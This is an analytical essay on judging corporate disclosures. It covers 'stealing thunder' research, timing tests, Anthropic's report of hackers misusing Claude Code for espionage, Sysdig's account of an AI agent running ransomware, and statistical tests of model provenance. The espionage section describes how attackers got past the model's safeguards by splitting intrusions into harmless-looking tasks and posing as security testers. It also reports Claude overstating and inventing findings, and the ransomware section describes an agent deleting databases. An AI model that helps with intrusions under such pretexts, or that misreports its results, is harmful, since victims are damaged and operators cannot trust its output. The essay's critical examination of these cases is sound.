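A company with bad news about itself must often choose whether to publish it before somebody else does. Lawyers and psychologists call disclosing it first "stealing thunder", and the early experiments on it used mock trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993), 257 students each received one of three versions of an assault case. The first version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in the second the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence mentioned it first and the prosecutor repeated it. The fact did significantly less damage when the defence had raised it first. A second experiment, with 148 students and a negligence case, had the same result, and the analysis suggested that disclosing the fact first worked by making the speaker more credible.

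Most experiments on companies find that revealing bad news first helps, but they differ on the conditions under which it does. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, ran three experiments in which a company or a third party revealed the same bad news. Confessing considerably reduced the damage for companies that already had a poor reputation and made no difference for those with a good one. In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, well-regarded companies that confessed ended up with more trust than badly regarded ones that did. The two results can both be right despite the apparent conflict, because a company that starts with more trust may well finish with more, whoever breaks the news. The Dutch experiment also found that confessing first worked better for a harmful product than for a moral failing.

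Disclosing bad news oneself probably has only a small effect on trust. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) pools six of the team's own experiments, including the unsuccessful ones, with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who took a forbidden donation or a doctor whose patient came to harm, and learned of it from either the man himself or somebody else. They rated him as more trustworthy when he confessed (a correlation of 0.13, or under 2 per cent of the variation in ratings) and more credible (a correlation of 0.09). He gained further trust by explaining why he had come forward or how he had found the problem. The experiments concerned individuals, not companies, and the students had no money or data at stake.

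Silence seems to be a poor alternative. *Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing* (Clementson, Zhao and Beatty, 2024) tested responses to a political scandal on 905 US voters. Confessing first and apologising both did better than stonewalling, changing the subject or saying nothing.

The benefit also depends on the audience not noticing the tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that it stopped working once the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the other side had used it on them. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found the same for organisations when participants knew the message was meant to persuade them. AI companies have a wary audience, with rivals and journalists ready to point out the tactic, so the companies may gain less from it than the laboratory results suggest.

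All this research measures whether people believe a confession, not whether they should. In the politician's case, the facts were the same whoever revealed them, so the extra trust came only from who spoke first. A quick admission can therefore be as calculated as a well-timed accusation. Under the bombshell model, it still deserves some credit, because a company that publishes early gives outsiders more time to discover what it omitted.

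None of these experiments covers a developer that accuses a rival, since the damaging information in that case is about another company. Some announcements accuse someone else and also reveal the developer's own failure. When Anthropic complained of fraudulent accounts, for example, it was also admitting that it had let them in.

### Better tests of timing

A fair test starts with a list of events, written before anyone looks at the disclosures. The list should specify which kinds of event count, how close together the event and disclosure must be, and whether the disclosure has to come first. The order matters because legislators sometimes call a hearing in response to a disclosure, and the company can hardly have timed the disclosure to a hearing that hadn't been called.

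The tester then applies the list to all of the company's disclosures, not only the one that attracted suspicion. Suppose the company has published ten, and a random date has a 40 per cent chance of falling near an event on the list. Chance alone would produce about four matches. Six or more would occur about 17 per cent of the time, which is unremarkable, but eight or more would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the ten dates as independent, so it would mislead if the company always publishes in the same month as its annual conference.

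Comparing a company with itself also avoids mistaking a difference between companies for an effect of timing, as researchers who studied Friday announcements did. Share prices react less to company news on Fridays, and the usual explanation was that investors are already thinking about the weekend (Vedrashko, 2016, *Are Friday Announcements Special?*). *Are Friday announcements special?* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) found that the companies that make announcements on Fridays get a weaker reaction on every other weekday too. After correcting for this, it found no evidence that investors pay less attention on Fridays.

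An AI developer that publishes a threat report every quarter will eventually publish one in the week of a hearing, so that coincidence reveals very little. Timing reveals more when the company departs from its usual schedule. If it normally takes two or three months from detection to publication, a report that came out after three weeks, just before a vote, is worth questioning, as is one that came out after nine months.

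Other behaviour can strengthen the case that timing was deliberate. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) concluded that only earnings announcements made on Friday evenings looked like deliberate opportunism. These contained the worst news, and insiders then traded in the direction of that news, which was much better evidence of intent than the day of the week.

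A tester also has to ask whether the company controlled the date. The New York Times, not OpenAI, chose to reveal the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI on 4 July 2024, a US national holiday and a convenient day to release bad news. Gratton and colleagues describe two cases from the 2016 presidential election that raise the same question. FBI director James Comey announced eleven days before the vote that he was reopening an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that he had been briefed on the new material only the day before, while critics maintained that the FBI had had it for weeks. The Washington Post published an eleven-year-old recording of Donald Trump a month before the vote, and said it had obtained the unedited video only hours earlier. If Comey's and the Post's accounts are right, neither had much opportunity to wait for a better date.

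Controlling the timing of a disclosure also requires foresight. A company can plan around a scheduled event but not around an earthquake. *Media attention and strategic timing in politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2022) found that, over four decades, US presidents were more likely to sign executive orders on the eve of days when other stories dominated the news. The link held only when that news was predictable, which is what deliberate planning should produce. It was strongest for orders likely to attract bad publicity.

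In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya applied the same idea to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli attacks were more likely when predictable events were about to dominate the next day's US news, but only if the attacks risked civilian casualties and could be postponed without too much disadvantage. Foerderer and Schuetz also relied on predictable news in their study of data breaches.

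An equivalent test for an AI developer would compare how often its disclosures fall near scheduled events, such as committee votes and its own launches, with how often they fall near surprises, such as a rival's unannounced model. If the disclosures cluster around both equally, planning is a poor explanation for their timing. But the test needs dozens of disclosures, and most developers have not published that many. It also can't show whether any single disclosure was timed, because a company that timed nine reports may have published the tenth when it was ready.

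### Does the motive matter?

A claim is true or false whatever the reason for publishing it, so some people object that timing and motive are irrelevant. Logically, they are right. Mistral's confirmation of its leak also served as advertising, but that made no difference because anyone could try the leaked model. Critics had good reason to suspect the FCC's motives too, but the inspector general still needed the agency's records to show that its claim was wrong.

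The objection is much weaker when the company withholds its evidence, because readers then have only its word, and a reason to exaggerate affects how credible that is. In the example where honest companies never choose their dates, a convenient date cut the chance of a real incident to 80 per cent, or odds of about 4 to 1. The odds stay there if nobody can look for traces of the incident. But suppose an independent security firm finds traces that are fifty times as likely if the incident happened as if the company invented it. By Bayes' rule, the odds then rise to almost 200 to 1, and the date hardly matters.

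Readers can also count a motive twice. A developer that campaigns for chip controls would benefit from evidence of Chinese copying at any time, so a careful reader should discount its claims for that motive before considering when they were published. They shouldn't then apply the full discount again because the post appeared in the week of a hearing.

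## How well did Anthropic's 2025 report of AI-run espionage stand up to checking?

In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese government hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that Claude had done most of the work. It published no technical traces that outsiders could search for, so readers had little evidence besides the company's word. By the next day security researchers were arguing about how much Claude had done, whether the hackers worked for China, and whether the report was mainly an advertisement.

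### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic released its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November with a shorter announcement. It had detected the operation in mid-September. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later told a congressional hearing that this was within two weeks of the hackers' first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It didn't explain in the report why it took roughly seven more weeks to publish.

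Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but named no victims. If a handful means three to five, the hackers got into 10 to 17 per cent of their targets.

The hackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. A person chose the targets and gave approval at certain points, such as before Claude attacked a weakness it had found.

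Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results. For instance, Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work.

Anthropic's announcement originally gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company openly corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the first figure may have been hundreds of times too high. The lower figure is weaker evidence that an AI was making the decisions. Several requests a second is too fast for a person typing, which shows that the hackers used automation, but an ordinary script could have sent them.

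### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check a threat report in several ways. If the report includes indicators of compromise, a match in another organisation's records is independent evidence. Other analysts can take apart any samples of malicious code and compare them with the work of known groups. A victim can confirm that an intrusion happened, though many prefer to keep quiet. Another security firm can report the same activity from its own data, which is much stronger evidence than a news story repeating the first firm's account. Analysts also usually state how confident they are, based on how good they think their evidence is, but this isn't further evidence.

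| Means of checking | What Anthropic supplied on GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None in public; some to partners in private |
| Samples of malicious code | None; it said the hackers relied mostly on common open-source tools |
| Confirmation by victims | None; it named no victims |
| Matching sightings by other firms | None cited |
| Stated confidence | "High confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, in the announcement; none for the 80 to 90 per cent |

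The missing indicators drew the most specific criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a hacker known as djnn, who said such a report would normally contain domain names, file hashes, the intruders' tools, and advice on detection. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity had also concluded that hackers believed to be linked to China were using language models, but it released indicators and acknowledged that no single piece of its evidence was conclusive.

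Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the recipients included rival AI developers. Private sharing can protect the organisations that receive the indicators, and rivals would have some reason to say so if the indicators were worthless. But the only reason Klein gave for withholding them from everyone else was that the company didn't want to share them with the general public. It may have been protecting its detection methods.

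Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude and what Claude answered, but it could not see the victims' networks directly. Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so its transcripts were weak evidence of an intrusion. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successful intrusions but did not explain how. It had contacted affected organisations, which may have been able to confirm them.

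Even so, the attacks probably took place. Anthropic told the authorities and the targets about them, and either could have contradicted an invented story. Graham repeated the account under oath. The company also admitted that hackers had used prompts to get its model to help them, which it would be unlikely to invent. The number of successful intrusions is less certain, because only Anthropic and the victims know what counted as one.

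### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic benefited from the publicity, as its critics pointed out. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies asking for them. LeCun said Anthropic wanted open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released such models, so LeCun also had an interest in the argument.

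Parts of the report read like an advertisement. Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers misused also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case.

The company had also overstated what its models could do in security before. In 2024 its security chief claimed that one of them could find complex software flaws with trivial prompting. A researcher then pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the repair in the security chief's example, The Stack reported. Sceptics were also alert because MIT's business school had recently withdrawn a working paper on the role of AI in ransomware after experts, including Beaumont, ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

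The report helped Anthropic make its case in Washington. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) cited it in inviting the company to the hearing on 17 December. There, Graham asked for more government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and help for defenders. He also supported keeping advanced AI chips from China. The campaign is weak support for chip controls, since the hackers used an American model on American servers and needed no advanced chips of their own. Graham argued that Chinese developers with enough chips could train models at least as good at hacking, and that attacks using them would be harder to detect.

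The committee called the hearing in response to the report, so the close dates do not suggest that Anthropic timed the report deliberately. Anthropic may have expected such attention, but so would a company that was only reporting an alarming discovery.

### Was it a Chinese state group?

Anthropic's report included almost none of the company's grounds for blaming China, but Klein and Graham gave some afterwards. They said the network the hackers used to disguise themselves, and some of their behaviour, resembled those of earlier Chinese state hackers. They also said the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and that the hackers kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, and didn't work at weekends or on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

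The working hours are among the weakest of these clues, because they fit anyone with an office job in the same time zone and a careful group could fake them. The holiday would narrow the possibilities, but neither man named it, and it is hard to fit into the published dates. China's autumn public holidays began on 1 October that year, by which time Anthropic's ten days of banning accounts should have been over, though the accounts may have been active outside the dates Anthropic gave. The choice of targets is also weak evidence, because many governments would like to spy on technology companies and other governments.

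The disguised network could be much better evidence. If the hackers used servers that other investigators had already tied to a particular Chinese group, the overlap would be hard to explain as coincidence. Anthropic didn't identify the servers or the earlier group, so outsiders can't tell how close the resemblance was. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave readers more to compare, stating that the company's attribution of a different group was consistent with public reports linking that group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation.

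Some researchers found the choice of Claude strange. Tiffany Saade, who studies AI security at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state hacker with access to private models would be unlikely to use an American service that watches for misuse. She suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. Graham said the hackers had picked the best technology available, an explanation that flatters Anthropic but is reasonable. He also described elaborate efforts to avoid detection, which don't fit well with wanting to be noticed. However, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who did use a Chinese model, DeepSeek, to run attacks.

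China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The ministry would probably have said this whether or not Anthropic's report was accurate.

Anthropic may well be right about China, but its public evidence supports a Chinese connection better than it supports state sponsorship. The timing of lunch breaks can suggest where people work, but not who pays them. Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with Linwei Ding, because they could prove his theft more easily than his wish to help the Chinese government.

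### How much of the work did Claude do?

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is difficult to interpret because Anthropic never clearly defined what it was a percentage of. In the report it is a share of "tactical" work, while in the announcement it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham called it a share of the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, but in his spoken testimony he called it a share of the work that had previously required humans. These measures could give very different results, because scanning a network can involve thousands of requests while choosing whom to attack can involve only one decision.

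None of them seems to include building the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Suppose, for illustration, that attacking one target took 100 hours, that Claude did 85 of them, and that people had already spent 200 hours building the software. Claude's share of the total would be 28 per cent for a single target. If the hackers reused the software on thirty targets, it would be about 80 per cent. Both figures would be correct, but the second better describes Anthropic's worry that a few people could now attack many organisations. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

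Anthropic said it based its estimate on the volume and pace of the requests, and on the fact that Claude read far more data than it wrote. The imbalance between reading and writing is good evidence that Claude was processing stolen material in bulk. It is weaker evidence that Claude was working independently, since a person could also give a model a large file and ask for a short answer.

The report gives two examples of how Claude and the operator divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the time, but those minutes included the decisions to break in and to take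 the data.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the hackers could have got such good results. He asked why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other people struggle, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. But Anthropic's figure was the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded or obeyed. By Anthropic's own account, most of the intrusions failed.

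Beaumont objected that the hackers had invented nothing new. Graham agreed that the techniques were familiar, and Lawfare said the use of open-source tools was just what one would expect. The objection is a reason not to call the attack sophisticated, but it has little bearing on whether Claude ran the tools.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, raised a better objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks Claude had really sped up, which ones ordinary software could have done as well, or how often people had intervened. Anthropic could have answered much of this by publishing extracts from the transcripts with dangerous details removed.

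Other work makes the general claim easier to believe. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already built a similar system that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. In the DeepSeek case, Unit 42 found that the model had searched for targets and started attacks by itself, although the hacker also broke into systems manually. This evidence counters the suspicion that models of the time couldn't have done such things, but none of it is direct evidence of GTG-1002.

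Claude probably carried out most of the steps once an intrusion was under way, while people designed the system, picked the targets and made the main decisions. Several accounts made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Josh Brecheen, who co-chaired the House hearing, spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction", and CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least thirty organisations, when thirty was the number they had targeted.

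### Sysdig's AI-run ransomware

A similar dispute followed in July 2026 over ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Michael Clark reported what he called the first documented case of a complete extortion operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company that sells tools for detecting such attacks. By his account, an AI agent got into one server through a known flaw, moved on to a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted entire databases. It left a ransom note but never saved the encryption key, so paying would not have helped.

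Clark published far more than Anthropic had, including network addresses, extracts from the attack code and a timeline accurate to the second. His best evidence of autonomy is the agent's response to a failed login. The agent had created an administrator account that didn't work, and 31 seconds after the login failed, it sent 15 lines of new code that corrected the specific mistake. A person could hardly have found the mistake and written the fix that quickly. A script with a prepared alternative could have responded as fast, but the agent made similarly specific corrections to several unrelated errors.

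The code also contained plain-language comments explaining each step, which people seldom write in commands they will use only once. This suggests that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked for it and run it. Stronger evidence is that the agent read text that had been planted on the target (wording that suggests Sysdig was watching through a decoy) and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

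The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that is a standard example in programmers' documentation. Clark suggested the model might have copied it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the criminals may have supplied it. Clark left the question open because he couldn't see the instructions they had given the agent. With GTG-1002, by contrast, Anthropic could see the instructions but not the victims' systems.

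News coverage soon went beyond the evidence. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) said in its headline that there was "no human at the keyboard". Clark then told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, a partial repost of a TechCrunch story, concluded that this didn't contradict Sysdig's original claim. That is fair if "end-to-end" means from the first break-in to the ransom note, but "complete extortion operation" could easily suggest that the agent had also picked its victim.

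Accounts of where the database password came from became more definite with each retelling. Clark wrote in his report that the source was unknown. The agent hadn't found the password on the victim's systems, and CyberScoop took this as a sign that a person had obtained it earlier. TechCrunch attributed that inference to Clark, reporting that he said somebody had stolen the password separately and given it to the operation. That may be what happened, but the published technical evidence shows only that the agent already had the password.

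Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, complained that many reports had lost sight of the person behind the attack. He thought the attacker was probably an amateur who had failed to save the key or provide their own payment address (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The lost key supports his view, but Clark's evidence doesn't settle whether the address was the attacker's own. Sysdig had not linked the attacker to any known group or government.

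The attack Sysdig reported is better documented than the GTG-1002 campaign, but most of the documentation comes from Sysdig. Brandefense, another security firm, said that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the attack. Sysdig did not name the victim. The victim could confirm the damage, but probably not whether a person or a model had typed the commands.

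## Can outsiders tell whether one model was copied from another?

In the disputes over Anthropic's espionage report and Sysdig's ransomware report, the company making the claim held most of the evidence. An accusation of copying can be easier to check, because the suspect model is itself evidence, and outsiders can often download it or at least send it questions. Researchers have developed provenance tests, which are statistical tests of whether one model derives from another. They are good at detecting copied weights when both models are public, but much less reliable for distillation, where the copyist takes only a model's answers.

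### Comparing the weights

A developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small calculating elements called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If two developers start from separate random numbers, the first unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the other model's first unit than its five-hundredth. If one developer starts from the other's finished weights, each unit usually still resembles the other model's unit in the same position, even after a lot of further training.

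Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. Their null hypothesis, meaning the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models started from independent random numbers. In each layer, they pair the units of one model with those of the other so that the partners are as alike as possible. They compare either the units' weights or their activations, which are the numbers the units produce while the model processes text. They then check whether partners sit in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

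r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. Suppose a layer has five units, and the first model's units pair with units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of the second. The third and fourth units are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 instead, Σd² is 26 and r is −0.3. An r of 0.9 or more would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time with five units, but with 10,000 units even an r of 0.05 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

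That chance is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Zhu and colleagues combine the p-values from all the layers into one. The null hypothesis concerns only the random starting numbers, so two developers who train on the same text don't produce a false match.

The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's smallest Llama 2 model. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. To check for false matches, the researchers also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random numbers. They calculated 16 p-values for this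 pair at various stages of training, and only one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that the random starting numbers leave a distinctive trace in models trained on identical data.

The test also linked the model that "Miqu Dev" leaked in January 2024 to Llama 2, so Mistral had apparently built it on Meta's weights. The test does not identify who leaked the model.

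A copyist can easily defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which uses the fact that each unit in many language models has two sets of incoming weights that a copyist has to move together. The researchers match units between the two models once with each set, then check whether the two matchings agree. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed much as p-values should be. It also works on models with different architectures, and it still detected a copy after the researchers retrained any one of the copy's 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. A more determined copyist might still escape it. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

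The biggest limitation is that the tester needs the weights of both models. Outsiders can compare two public models, but only Anthropic could compare its own weights with the files that burner22 presented as an unfinished Anthropic model.

### Comparing only the answers

Outsiders can compare a suspect model's answers with those of its alleged parent even if a company offers the suspect only as a paid service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same first token. The test then compares the suspect in the same way with control models, which are similar in purpose to the alleged parent but are not the suspect's source. It reports a copy only if the suspect matches the alleged parent significantly more often than it matches every control.

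Suppose a suspect model matches its alleged parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest of ten controls on 560. The combined match rate is 59 per cent, so if the two counts are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.59 × 0.41 × 2/1,000), or about 0.022. The difference of 0.06 is about 2.7 standard errors. If the suspect were no closer to the alleged parent than to the control, chance would produce a difference this large in this direction about 0.3 per cent of the time.

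With ten controls, there are ten chances of getting a misleading result. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by ten, which gives 3.2 per cent, still below the usual limit of 5 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly less strict correction, under which the p-value for this suspect would also be below the limit.

The two counts aren't independent, because both come from the same prompts. The useful prompts are those on which the suspect matches the alleged parent or the control but not both. If the suspect matched only the parent on 160 prompts and only the control on 100, z would be about 3.7. Treating the counts as independent would then understate the evidence.

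This arithmetic shows that the suspect resembles the alleged parent more than it resembles the controls, but it doesn't prove copying, because shared training data can cause the same resemblance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with two Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained separately on two versions of the same text collection. Their answers matched 79.8 per cent of the time, while a model that was actually built from one of them matched its parent only 77.1 per cent of the time. By the z-test, the chance of the two separately trained models matching that closely by coincidence was about 1 in 100,000.

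Using more prompts doesn't solve this, because a small resemblance from shared data can then become highly significant. With 10,000 prompts, for example, match rates of 62 and 60 per cent would give a z of about 2.9. Nikolić and colleagues saw this when they tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with about 4 billion weights. On their benchmark of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall (the share of real copies found) from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered precision (the share of reported copies that were real) from 95 to 92 per cent. With 3,000 prompts, recall across the two benchmarks was 80 to 90 per cent and precision was 90 to 95 per cent.

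The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to about 55 per cent on one benchmark and below 10 per cent on the other, which included specialised models. Medical models resemble each other, so a tester who uses only general models as controls may mistake the shared subject for copying.

High precision on a benchmark may not carry over to real accusations. Suppose a test finds 85 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of independent models. About 94 per cent of the models it flags will be copies if half the suspects are copies, but only about 47 per cent will be if one suspect in twenty is a copy.

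### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by using the order of a model's training text. Developers normally shuffle the text, so another company with exactly the same documents would be very unlikely to use them in the same order. The order affects the model because language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on.

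The tester samples passages from the alleged parent's training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If passages that came later in training tend to be more probable, the suspect probably derives from that training run. If the suspect is independent of the run, the probabilities should not correlate with the training order. The correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.005 can't be distinguished from chance with a hundred passages, but with a million passages, a correlation that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

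The researchers tested over 40 models that other people had built from Pythia and from OLMo, another openly documented family. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The test failed most clearly on three small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so escaping the test this way would leave a copyist with a much worse model. The researchers also found signs that EleutherAI had trained one of its own models on a different version of the data from the one it documented.

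Only someone with the training data in its original order can run this test. Developers rarely publish that data, partly because of copyright. They could run the test themselves, but outsiders would then have to trust the result. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles, so that others could repeat the test. Money isn't much of an obstacle. The researchers estimated that testing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices.

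The researchers also tried to detect a copy from text it had already produced, without sending it any prompts. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect model's text. Another worked with a few hundred, but the tester had to retrain part of the parent model several times with the data in a different order.

Two methods from 2026 require less access. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, plus the alleged parent's scores for possible next tokens. *Forty Questions* (2026) asks for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color", and 92.5 per cent of the time it correctly identifies which of 94 models is answering. This could expose a company that resells someone else's model under a new name, but it can't identify a model that isn't among the 94.

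### Pangu and Llama3-V

Two disputes over copied weights involved alleged parents that anyone could download. They were about credit and honesty, not break-ins.

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei had presented as its own work, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the numbers are spread in each attention matrix, part of the weights that help a model relate each word to the others. They then compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last between models. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlation averaged 0.927 over four types of matrix. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

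They concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had duplicated some of Qwen's parts to make a larger model and then trained that model further. They found similar patterns in a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models. *modelDNA* later adopted this fingerprint as its main measure of ancestry.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in a public statement, saying it had not made the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Critics of the fingerprint said online that the same calculation gave high correlations for other models with no known connection.

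The criticism is reasonable, because two sequences that rise steadily will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. For example, the correlation between 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 is 0.99. If the spread of the weights tends to change smoothly with depth, two unrelated models could produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues called such a close match between independent models extremely unlikely, but they had no null hypothesis like Zhu's for calculating the probability. They also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, whose models share training methods. If shared methods can produce 0.9, a score of 0.927 is less remarkable than it looks beside the usual 0.3 to 0.7. *Transformers Are Born Biased* objects more broadly that existing fingerprints largely track the kind of data a model learned from, not its ancestry.

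The fingerprint justified asking Huawei for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied Qwen. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders could run the second version of Zhu's test, which allows for different architectures and would provide better evidence.

The Llama3-V case was much clearer. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images, and presented it as their own. Users soon noticed that its structure and code nearly matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters from bamboo slips held at Tsinghua, although MiniCPM's developers had never published the scans of the slips they used to train their model. Within days the two students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

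Two models may both reproduce facts from Wikipedia because both developers downloaded it. The bamboo slips were much better evidence of copying because the Llama3-V team had no obvious way to get the unpublished scans. The apology then settled the matter without a formal test.

### When the copyist takes only answers

A distilled model has its own random starting weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) shows that a weight test can miss distillation completely. Distilled students scored about 0.002 on a scale where descendants score close to 1, even though their answers had become more like the teacher's. Fine-tuned, pruned or compressed models scored at least 0.855. Testers who suspect distillation therefore have to look at what the student writes.

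Models commonly give another company's name when asked what they are, though this is the evidence of copying that attracts the most attention. DeepSeek V3 has called itself ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has introduced itself as Claude. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that about 60 per cent of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once when asked short questions about their identity, although the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post about a survey of 102 models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

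People have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and developers collect web pages to train new models. A model trained on those pages can learn that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT, and can pick up ChatGPT's common phrases and ways of arranging an answer, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a question. Any test that relies on resemblance can therefore falsely indicate copying.

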